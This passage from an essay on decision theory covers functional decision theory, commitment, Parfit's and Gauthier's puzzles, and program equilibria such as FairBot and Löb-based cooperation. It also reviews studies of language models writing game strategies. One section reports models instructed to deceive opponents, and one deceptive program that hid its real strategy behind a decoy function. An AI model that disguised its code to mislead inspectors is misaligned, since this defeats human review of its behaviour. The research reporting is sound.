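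Subjunctive dependence doesn't settle the matter either. The forum essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem because the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that the prediction and the act must agree only insofar as the predictor made no errors. If an agent takes the left box when it contains a bomb, the predictor has made an error.

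Until she chooses, though, the bomb is much more likely to mean that she will take the right box than that the predictor has made a mistake. Even if she had been 99.9999% sure that she would take the left box, seeing the bomb should make her think the odds are about 10¹⁸ to 1 that she will take the right one.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, conceded that one version of MacAskill's argument works for human beings. If the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. A UDT agent cares about what happens to the real person in either case, but a human might care only about whoever is now looking at the bomb, and that person has nothing to gain from the left box. Another commenter objected that even a person with such selfish values would have wanted, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to taking the left box. Dai agreed, but imagined her answering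 that she had made no binding commitment, so taking the right box was rational for her. He wrote that he was "not sure how to reply to that" unless someone could show that those values were mistaken.

### Rational dispositions and rational acts

One can accept both calculations. It may be best to be the sort of person who would take the left box, but irrational to take it. Parfit called this kind of combination "rational irrationality". Burgess and Joyce hold a similar view of CDT, accepting that an agent may rationally plan one thing and later do another.

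Gauthier disagreed, holding in his early work that if someone acquires a disposition because she reasonably believes it will make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh explains that, on this view, the correct theory of rationality is whichever one would best advance our aims if we obeyed it. An agent whose theory lets her keep promises even when doing so leaves her worse off will often do better than one whose theory does not.

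Parfit's counterexample in *Reasons and Persons* resembles Bomb. A man shares an island with a companion who has a bomb and always carries out his threats, even when that makes him worse off too. The companion forces the man to work by threatening to blow them both up. The man frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. But one day the companion forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless the man hands over a coconut. The man ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit thought the man had good reason to acquire the disposition but that acting on it was irrational.

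Parfit returned to the dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). He accepted, for the sake of argument, Gauthier's claim that people are too translucent to fake their dispositions. It might then be better for someone to really be disposed to ignore threats, but Parfit denied that this would make it rational to act on that disposition. This seems generally right. For example, a quick temper might protect someone from being cheated without making each outburst rational.

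The philosopher Edward McClennen defended follow-through differently, with his theory of resolute choice (1990). A resolute agent compares whole plans at the outset, adopts the best, and then treats having adopted it as a reason to carry it out. Andreou describes the difficulty such a view has to overcome, which is that a commitment seems redundant if the agent still prefers what she committed to and irrational if she does not.

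Some arguments Andreou surveys hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. This is plausible for someone tempted to skip a day's exercise, but less so for someone who finds a bomb in a box she expected to be empty. Other arguments hold that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act one does not prefer. In Bomb, this reasoning is very close to the inference from dispositions to acts that Parfit rejected.

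Gauthier later narrowed his own view. MacIntosh reports that Gauthier's 1984 theory covered both assurances that one will cooperate and threats to retaliate, while his 1994 theory, which he set out in *Assure and Threaten*, covered only assurances. The revised test compares carrying out the plan with how the agent would have fared if she had never adopted it:

- The hitchhiker who pays is $1,000 poorer, but without his policy he would probably still be in the desert, so he should pay.
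- Row, in Schelling's game, gets 0 if she carries out her failed threat. She would have got 1 if she had never made it, so she should drop it.
- The agent who takes the bomb dies, whereas without her policy she would almost certainly have paid $100 and lived. She should take the right box.

This test separates the hitchhiker from the bomb, as many people want, but an agent who applies it pays $100 almost every time she faces the two boxes. She would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left, and the predictor foresees this and puts one there. More generally, others can count on her to keep promises that have benefited her, but not to carry out threats that have failed.

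### Intending what one will have no reason to do

The dispute about the act also affects whether an agent can have the disposition at all. The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed this in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she passes, she will receive the money before it is time to drink. She does not have to drink to keep it.

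The difficulty is forming the intention. She knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking will only make her ill. So she expects not to drink, and she cannot intend to do something she is sure she will not do. Kavka concluded that a person's intentions depend on her reasons for acting, and that a reward for having the intention is not enough. His rules also leave her without a binding device, since they forbid outside incentives, such as a bet that she will drink, and tricks such as hypnosis.

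If a day's illness is as bad as losing $1,000, the stakes are the same as the hitchhiker's, with a scanner in place of the driver. An FDT agent can pass the scan because she thinks she should drink and expects to, so she can sincerely intend it. Gauthier's 1994 test also supports drinking, since someone who drinks is ill for a day but far richer than if she had never formed the intention.

Someone who agrees with Parfit about acts is in a harder position. She would like to have the intention, but she thinks drinking would be irrational and expects to act rationally. She might try to treat the intention as a promise to herself, but she could release herself from it whenever she liked. To get the million, she would have to change herself in a way that did not depend on finding a reason to drink, and Kavka's rules forbid the obvious ways of doing this.

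The same holds in Bomb. A person who thinks it rational to have the left-box disposition but irrational to act on it still needs some way to acquire it, perhaps training or habit. That is a commitment device, even if it works entirely inside her head. A person who thinks the act itself is rational doesn't need one. An agent's beliefs about rationality therefore affect which policies she can have, and so what others can predict about her.

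### FDT as a theory of commitment

Schwarz distinguishes binding oneself from deciding. Someone who binds herself to take one box, he argues, turns her future self into something like an automaton, who takes one box without deciding to. He is somewhat sympathetic to a proposal by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that ideally rational agents need this capacity, which would let them bind themselves in advance even for problems they never expected to face. Schwarz treats FDT as one of several theories that generalise this idea. Followers of these theories deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose, rather than acting blindly.

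Schmied proposes keeping FDT's recommendations while dropping the claim that following them is rational. He suggests that FDT's defenders have been working on a separate subject, which he calls commitment theory. An agent makes one "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to do. She then pays drivers who rescue her, and in the rewritten Bomb she takes the left box. She doesn't have to believe that dying is rational or that her choice changes the past. In Schmied's telling, she desperately tries to take the right box and finds that she can't.

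If this reading is correct, the agent has committed herself by changing her character, and others can predict her because of that change, so predictability has not replaced commitment. Whether she has made a binding commitment in the sense used here depends on what stops her from taking the right box. If she is unable to take it, she has removed an option. If she could take it but would find living with the betrayal unbearable, she has attached a penalty to it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different agent, who could take the right box without penalty but leaves it because she thinks she has a reason to, and Parfit's objection applies to that reason.

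Schmied believes that people can make such commitments, and compares them to telling oneself to get up early and then doing it. Getting up early is much easier than burning to death, and he accepts that whether anyone could follow the principle that far is an empirical question. However, a person who sincerely adopts the policy but would lose her nerve is in little danger, because the predictor almost always foresees this and she pays $100.

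The timing of the commitment also matters, because under CDT an agent has reason to commit only if doing so can still affect a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following CDT would therefore abandon it for future problems but keep following it in any problem of this kind already under way. The predictor in Bomb made her forecast long ago, so an agent who had not committed by then would have no causal reason to commit to the left box now. An FDT agent would take it anyway. Schmied replies that this doesn't matter in practice, because nobody has predicted people closely enough before they make the great commitment. That is reasonable for drivers and negotiators, but not for the predictor in Bomb.

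He does not regard commitment theory as the final account. He thinks anyone trying to show that taking the left box is correct will have to face metaphysical questions about alternate realities. In the comments on his essay, Wei Dai objected that it was too soon to give up the word "rational", because no one had ruled out an account on which agents should always do what is rational.

Schmied's proposal concerns FDT's updatelessness and also leaves open which other choices an agent should treat as varying with her own. An objection in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* bears on that question. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", he would probably never have been born.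 Schwarz concludes that an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a causal reasoner has a better life.

A defender might deny that father and son faced the same problem. If they did, the case is awkward for Schmied's reading, because the father was not predicting his son. No commitment the son made could have affected whether he was born, so he would never have wanted to bind himself to this choice.

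### Which problems are fair tests

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from how well FDT agents do, but this depends on which agents one compares, as with the travellers in the desert. Schwarz accepts that an engineer trying to build the agent with the highest lifetime utility should consider which choices it would come to face, but says the best design would still depend on the environment. If someone were set on punishing FDT agents, for example, the engineer should build a different kind of agent.

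Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people by arguing that a fair predictor responds to what agents do, not to how they decide. Bomb is also fair by this standard, because its predictor forecasts only which box the agent would take. FDT agents do better in Bomb on average, and the few who die are unlucky. But the problem's fairness doesn't settle whether an agent who sees the bomb in the left box should take that box.

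Schwarz challenges the standard with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. There is $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque one. This time, a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she expects that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everybody takes both boxes here. If the demons never err, the payoffs are:

| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
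|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The one-box disposition is therefore better only if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the agent's encounters with the two problems. Schwarz says nobody can tell which problem the agent is more likely to face without more information about the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded problems that punish an agent for what she would do in a different problem, such as one in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One argument for this exclusion is that in Newcomb's problem the agent earns the million by doing what the predictor rewards, whereas in the Revenge nothing she does with the boxes in front of her earns it. Schwarz considers the two problems analogous because each demon pays people for a disposition. He accepts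 that, on one reading of "fair", FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he regards that reading as tailored to FDT.

Demski offers a more exact definition. One can write many decision problems as a game tree with one player and some chance events. Each policy then has a definite expected value before play begins, and UDT selects the policy with the highest. CDT also requires the agent's choices to be best from each later point in the tree onwards, which leads the agent to take the right-hand box in Bomb. The definition makes the claim of superiority precise, but a causal theorist can object that it scores policies only from the starting point, which is the standard she disputes.

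A reader of Schwarz's discussion argued that the Revenge hardly matters in practice, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz doubted that these everyday cases support FDT, because real people also care about integrity, their reputations and one another. If he were building an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would choose a causal reasoner who cares about others. If she cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own, she prefers to stay silent, and anyone who knows her values can predict that she will. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

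## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other

A computer program can face something like Newcomb's predictor, because another program can take its source code as input and work out what it will do. Game theorists have studied games between such programs since the 1980s and have shown that two programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with no reputation at stake and no penalty for defecting. These results seem to support the claim that an agent whose reasoning others can read does not need to bind herself, but how strongly they do so depends on whether handing over a program is itself a way of binding oneself.

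### Submitting a program instead of choosing an act

Moshe Tennenholtz gave these games their standard form in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an action, and the players get the payoffs for those two actions in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

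*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, she gets −1 and the other gets 3. In the ordinary game, a player always gets 1 more by defecting.

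That reasoning no longer works when players submit programs, because each program reads the other and may respond to what it reads. A player's choice of program can therefore affect the other side's act through ordinary causation, so even a causal reasoner has to consider that effect. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. If one player submits DefectBot, which defects whatever it reads, the other can do no better than defect too.

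The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It can refer to its own code through a standard programming technique called quining. If both players submit CliqueBot, the codes match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

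This equilibrium is very fragile. Suppose one player adds a comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) to her code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the unedited program will defect against the edited one, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. The edited program also finds a mismatch and defects, so both players get 0. To cooperate, these programs must match letter for letter, which is a stricter requirement than reasoning alike, as the twins did in the earlier example.

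The players could add a list of other acceptable programs, but they would then have to agree on the list. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. This kind of cooperation requires the players to agree on a program's text beforehand, which is much of what they would do in making a contract.

### Programs that look for a proof

A better program would respond to its opponent's behavior rather than to the wording of its code. Barasz and colleagues describe one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also describe programs because any code can be written as a number.

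FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that everything its axioms prove is true. It is much harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code.

The programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first found the proof, which uses a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that whenever the axioms prove "if there is a proof of this sentence, then it is true", they also prove the sentence itself. This is surprising because one might expect reliable axioms to prove the "if" statement about every sentence, including those they can't prove.

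To apply the theorem to the two programs, F and G, let A be the sentence "F cooperates with G" and B the sentence "G cooperates with F".

1. F's code says that it cooperates if it finds a proof of B. The axioms therefore prove "if there is a proof of B, then A". From G's code, they also prove "if there is a proof of A, then B".
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract from it a proof of A and a proof of B.
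3. Putting these together, the axioms prove "if there is a proof of 'A and B', then A and B".
4. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, so the axioms prove "A and B".
5. Since a proof exists, both programs find what they are looking for, and both cooperate.

F and G don't need to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages and, to some extent, even use different axioms.

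Only step 4 is surprising. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence S that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of S, then both programs cooperate." If there is a proof of S, its existence can also be proved from the axioms. Combining that fact with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and by step 3, if there is such a proof, they do cooperate. So if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, so the argument has proved S, and it follows that both programs cooperate.

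F never has to simulate G simulating F, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) presented a similar puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% of them guessed that the search would fail and that the programs would defect.

### Limits on the search

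FairBot as described may search forever for a proof, which no real program can do. Critch and colleagues study a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which checks only proofs of up to k characters. The limit affects what can be proved. For example, a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters but fewer than a billion.

Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since confirmed this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem guarantees that a large enough k exists but doesn't specify its size.

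Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would also take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second, but someone would have to supply that proof beforehand.

CupodBot is a more trusting program than DupocBot. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone, whereas DupocBot's rule protects it from being exploited. But two CupodBots defect against each other. The argument that made the FairBots cooperate works equally well with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so each CupodBot finds a proof that the other will defect.

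When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their own set of axioms. CupodBot's code is DupocBot's code with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Under these axioms, exchanging the two words turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects.

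DupocBot also defects when an opponent's code is too complicated for it to analyse within its limit, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Like the honest traveller whom the driver disbelieves, such an opponent loses out because the other party can't tell that it would cooperate.

### Not cooperating with everyone

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever it reads, so the player who submitted FairBot gets 2 when she could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, while FairBot meets both.

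The payoffs to each program, if it can search without limit, are:

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an added comment | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

PrudentBot's second test needs stronger axioms than its first. A proof that FairBot would defect against DefectBot must show that FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates would fail. If Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, and the search would succeed. Peano arithmetic can't prove that it is free of contradictions, so the second test needs its consistency as an extra axiom.

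A PrudentBot with a limited proof search can't move to a stronger set of axioms and can only search longer. Duclaux and colleagues find that two such PrudentBots cooperate if a short enough proof exists and defect otherwise. Whether one exists depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, so the unlimited version's good results may not hold for a program that somebody could run.

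### What it means to suppose that one cooperates

FairBot's choice depends only on what it can prove the other program will do. An FDT agent facing its twin instead considers what would follow if its own procedure returned "cooperate". Critch and colleagues describe a program closer to the FDT agent, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CIMCIC cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot, and no opponent can exploit it.

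However, these proofs use "implies" in the weak sense of ordinary logic, where "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They said it would cooperate with CooperateBot, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that this is wrong. With a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against every opponent. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because a conditional counts as true when its first half is false. DIMCID would find a proof of this conditional and defect. A proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that DIMCID does defect, whatever its opponent does.

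This is an example of the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares concede in FDT. An agent who wants to know what would happen if she cooperated can't safely use ordinary logical implication, because if she is in fact going to defect, the premise that she cooperates is false and implies every conclusion. FairBot avoids the difficulty because it never evaluates what would follow from its own choice. The programs that cooperate most reliably therefore don't follow FDT's decision rule, although they behave as an FDT agent would want to.

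### Programs that run their opponents

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting move. If two players both submit this program with ε = 0.01, the programs simulate each other in a chain. Each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end, after 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that was running it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate every time.

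To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player switches to a program that cooperates with Oesterheld's with probability x. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. The player who switched gets 3 for each time it cooperates and pays 1 for each time she does, so her average payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)x) − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

With ε = 0.01 this is 0.03 + 1.97x. It is highest when x = 1, where she gets 2, as before. With these payoffs the equilibrium holds as long as ε is no more than two thirds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two players don't need to choose the same ε.

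This program is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time and loses 0.01 on average. But it needs no axioms, and it treats programs that behave the same way alike, so adding a comment to a program's code doesn't prevent cooperation. It is also a good model of how a person might break a deadlock of mutual caution, which requires someone to cooperate now and then without checking first.

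### Which outcomes programs can sustain

All these programs aim at mutual cooperation, but players can also use programs to enforce many other deals. Tennenholtz proved that every feasible outcome is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least what she can guarantee herself. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. An outcome is feasible if the players could get its payoffs on average by some choice of acts, including random ones. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee herself a payoff of 0 by defecting.

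Programs that read each other can sustain a deal that greatly favours the first player. For example, both players submit the same program, which checks whether the two codes match. If they differ, the program defects. If they match, the second player's copy always cooperates, while the first player's copy cooperates only 40% of the time. When the codes match, the first player gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 on average, and the second gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. Full cooperation would give the second player 2, but if she submits any other program, the first player's program defects and she gets at most 0, so she has no reason to switch.

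The proof for other games works the same way. The program does its part of the deal if the codes match, and otherwise holds the other player to the payoff she could have guaranteed herself.

Tennenholtz's construction depends on identical code, so it is as fragile as CliqueBot. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) examines how much of the folk theorem still holds if programs run each other instead of comparing code. It generalises Oesterheld's original program, which sustains only a limited range of outcomes, and proves a folk theorem for programs that can all see the same random numbers. Without shared random numbers, the generalised programs still sustain many more outcomes than the original, but simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's construction can.

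So code-reading makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Full cooperation, the lopsided deal and mutual defection are all program equilibria, and reading each other's code doesn't settle which one the players should aim for. This problem is more serious when they have to divide a gain, as in the ultimatum game.

Some evidence suggests that cooperation might nevertheless be the usual result. Duclaux and colleagues took eight simple programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and worked out the outcome of every pairing. The equilibria fell into three groups, with full, partial or no cooperation. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population they tried with these eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of populations with a set of ten programs.

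These results depend on which programs are available at the start. None of the eight programs chooses at random, so none could demand the 2.6 to 0.2 deal above. Learning agents may also fail to find the cooperative equilibria. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) mentions a study by Hutter in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle on cooperation.

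### Whether submission is a commitment

A player in these games can't change her program once the other player's program has read it. At that point she has given up every act except the one her program returns, which is a binding commitment by the definition used here. The games therefore don't show that predictability can replace commitment, even though nobody signs a contract or pays a penalty.

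Many who study these games describe submitting a program as a form of commitment. Tennenholtz was mainly interested in software that interacts over the internet, but Kalai and colleagues, who proved a related folk theorem, called the submitted programs "commitment devices", and Duclaux and colleagues use the same term. A causal reasoner can endorse submitting FairBot, because doing so causes the other program to cooperate. FairBot is in effect the enforceable promise that Schelling thought both sides needed, made on the condition that the other side makes one too.

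Duclaux and colleagues consider a game in which each player can replace her program with one that looks the same to the other side but does whatever she likes. They prove that, if neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Publishing a program is therefore useless unless the published program is the one that plays. If the players see only part of each other's programs, the outcomes they can sustain depend on which changes they would notice.

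A defender of FDT can reply that every deterministic agent is already like a submitted program. Her decision procedure determines what she will do given what she observes, just as FairBot's code does. Any last-minute reconsideration would also be part of that procedure, so anyone who had read all of it would have foreseen the result. On this view, submitting a program only lets others see how an agent would already act, without adding a new constraint.

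This is a good reply, but it assumes a lot. The other party must have read the whole procedure that will actually run, including any part that might overrule the rest. The procedure must not change between being read and being run, unless the reader can foresee the change. The reader must also be able to reach a conclusion, which DupocBot can't always do even when it has the complete code. No human negotiator fully meets any of these conditions, but software might meet them all if its owner couldn't replace it after the other side had read it.

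The reply also doesn't explain why the agent should have a cooperative procedure. DefectBot is deterministic and fully legible, yet it gets 0 against FairBot. In the program game, each player chooses her program before anyone reads it, which gives her an ordinary causal reason to choose well. An agent who is already running, and whom others have already read, doesn't get that choice. A causal reasoner in that position would defect, and the other side could foresee this, so both would get 0.

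FairBot is in much the same position as the hitchhiker in town. By the time it acts, it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If it could defect without changing anything else, its player would get 3 instead of 2. But a program that looked for a proof of cooperation and then defected would have different code, and the other FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates. FDT and CDT disagree about this last-moment choice just as they do about paying the driver. Program equilibrium doesn't settle that dispute, because its players choose code and never have to decide whether to follow it.

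It does show that an agent with such a procedure, if others can read it, needs no penalty or court. She also doesn't need to move first, because two conditional programs can each depend on the other. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with two institutions that inspect each other's policies, staff and culture. Each is disposed to cooperate once it knows that the other will. Their representatives sign a "cooperative affidavit", which predicts that both will cooperate and attaches the inspection records as evidence. The affidavit works because each institution reads it, concludes that the other will cooperate, and then cooperates itself. It is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

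Before signing the affidavit, the institutions had to adopt suitable policies and let outsiders examine them. The affidavit would be worthless if either institution could quietly change its policies the next day. Critch and colleagues warn that openness could even make things worse, because two institutions that cooperate by default but defect if they foresee defection might start defecting once they understood each other well enough, as two CupodBots do. They suggest that institutions change such policies before revealing their inner workings.

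### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people who wanted to test these ideas had to write the programs themselves, and the results were often poor. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored the code and played randomly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs instead. They first tested whether models could understand such code by asking them whether each of 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They removed comments and replaced informative names so that a model couldn't answer by recognising a famous strategy. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when they hid the names of the strategies and 84.2% when they scrambled every name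 in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

This accuracy is high, and newer models may well do better, since those tested date from 2025 or earlier. But the opponent in this test always does the same thing, so the models never had to resolve the circularity that arises when two programs' choices depend on each other.

The main experiment had ten separate runs of ten stages each. At each stage, a model called Kimi-K2 wrote a program for each player, and the two programs played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program could read its opponent's current code while it played. When the model rewrote each program for the next stage, it could see only the code the opponent had just used and the history of play.

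Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each player one of three aims. Some only had to maximise their score, others had to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and a third group could deceive their opponents wherever it helped. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

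The programs analysed their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. They still adapted to their opponents, but mostly between stages, when Kimi-K2 rewrote them. Another language model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the strategies after the first stage as developed independently of what the opponent had done. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and moved towards versions of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

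Tit-for-tat works without reading the opponent's code. Like Schelling's instalments, it relies on future rounds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether code-reading can support cooperation in a single round. If anything, it suggests that when programs can rely on repeated play, language models can use that more easily than they can analyse an opponent's code.

Players allowed to deceive took moderate advantage of the cooperative players, but did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative players and of deceptive players were both stable. In the Coin Game, players who simply maximised their scores took over.

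A program's code can be visible and still mislead a reader about what it does. In the Coin Game, one deceptive player planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while hiding this behind a decoy function that looked like a much simpler strategy. The program it produced left out the decoy, so the plan was never properly tested. The decoy might have misled a reader who relied on function names, but it would not have misled FairBot, which cooperates only if it has a proof of what the code does.

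In a smaller experiment that came closer to the theory, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code resembles their own, without requiring an exact match. The model wrote each player's program separately, so the players could not agree to use the same code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated in 305 of 306 moves.

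This suggests that programs can recognise each other without the exact match that CliqueBot requires. However, the instructions encouraged the model to cooperate at first and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback when the analysis of the code was inconclusive. Two programs that followed only this advice would also cooperate nearly all the time. To measure how much reading the code contributed, one would need to compare these programs with similar ones that could not see their opponents' code, or have them play a single round.

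Glass's game has no repeated rounds, and each player writes a strategy in plain English instead of code. A language model reads both strategies and decides whether the first player shares a sum equally or keeps it all. The players then swap roles. In a tournament of nine strategies, the one that always kept the money came last. The winner, called Mirror, shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it.

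Glass points out that when Mirror meets itself, its rule is consistent both with sharing and with keeping everything. FairBot's rule looks almost the same, but FairBot acts on proofs, and Löb's theorem shows that a proof of cooperation exists when it meets itself. Mirror's rule doesn't involve proofs, so no theorem determines what it does. The outcome therefore depended on how the language model acting as judge read the rule. It decided that Mirror would share with itself, but a more suspicious judge could have read the same rule and decided that Mirror would keep the money.

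## The prisoner's dilemma between players who read each other imperfectly

A program that can read its opponent's complete code can withhold cooperation until it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate. People have to judge one another from a face, a few remarks or a reputation, so they sometimes trust a defector or turn away someone who would have cooperated. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier worked out how accurate these judgements must be for a cooperative disposition to benefit the person who has it.

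### Constrained maximizers

Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the highest expected value for herself, so she breaks an agreement whenever she expects to gain by doing so. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements that benefit everyone who takes part, even when she could gain by breaking them, as long as she expects enough of the others to do the same.

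Neither player has a device that binds them to cooperate. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that the prisoner's dilemma excludes literal bonds, like the ropes that tied Odysseus to his mast. It also excludes any penalty or goodwill strong enough to make cooperating the better act.

A constrained maximizer estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, and she cooperates only if this gives her a higher expected payoff than mutual defection would. Suppose that exploiting the other player is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being exploited 0. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability x, cooperating is worth 2x/3 to her, which is more than the 1/3 from mutual defection when x is above 1/2. Defecting would be worth 1/3 more than cooperating whatever x is, which is why a straightforward maximizer defects.

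Whether the constrained disposition is advantageous depends on how well people can recognise it. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator and gets exploited. In all other meetings, both players defect and each gets 1/3.

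- A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 when she and another recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when somebody exploits her. Her average payoff is 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.
- A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever she exploits someone. Her average payoff is 1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained disposition therefore pays when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, or

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as defectors exploit them. If only a tenth are, the ratio must exceed 11, and even if nearly everyone is, it must exceed 2.

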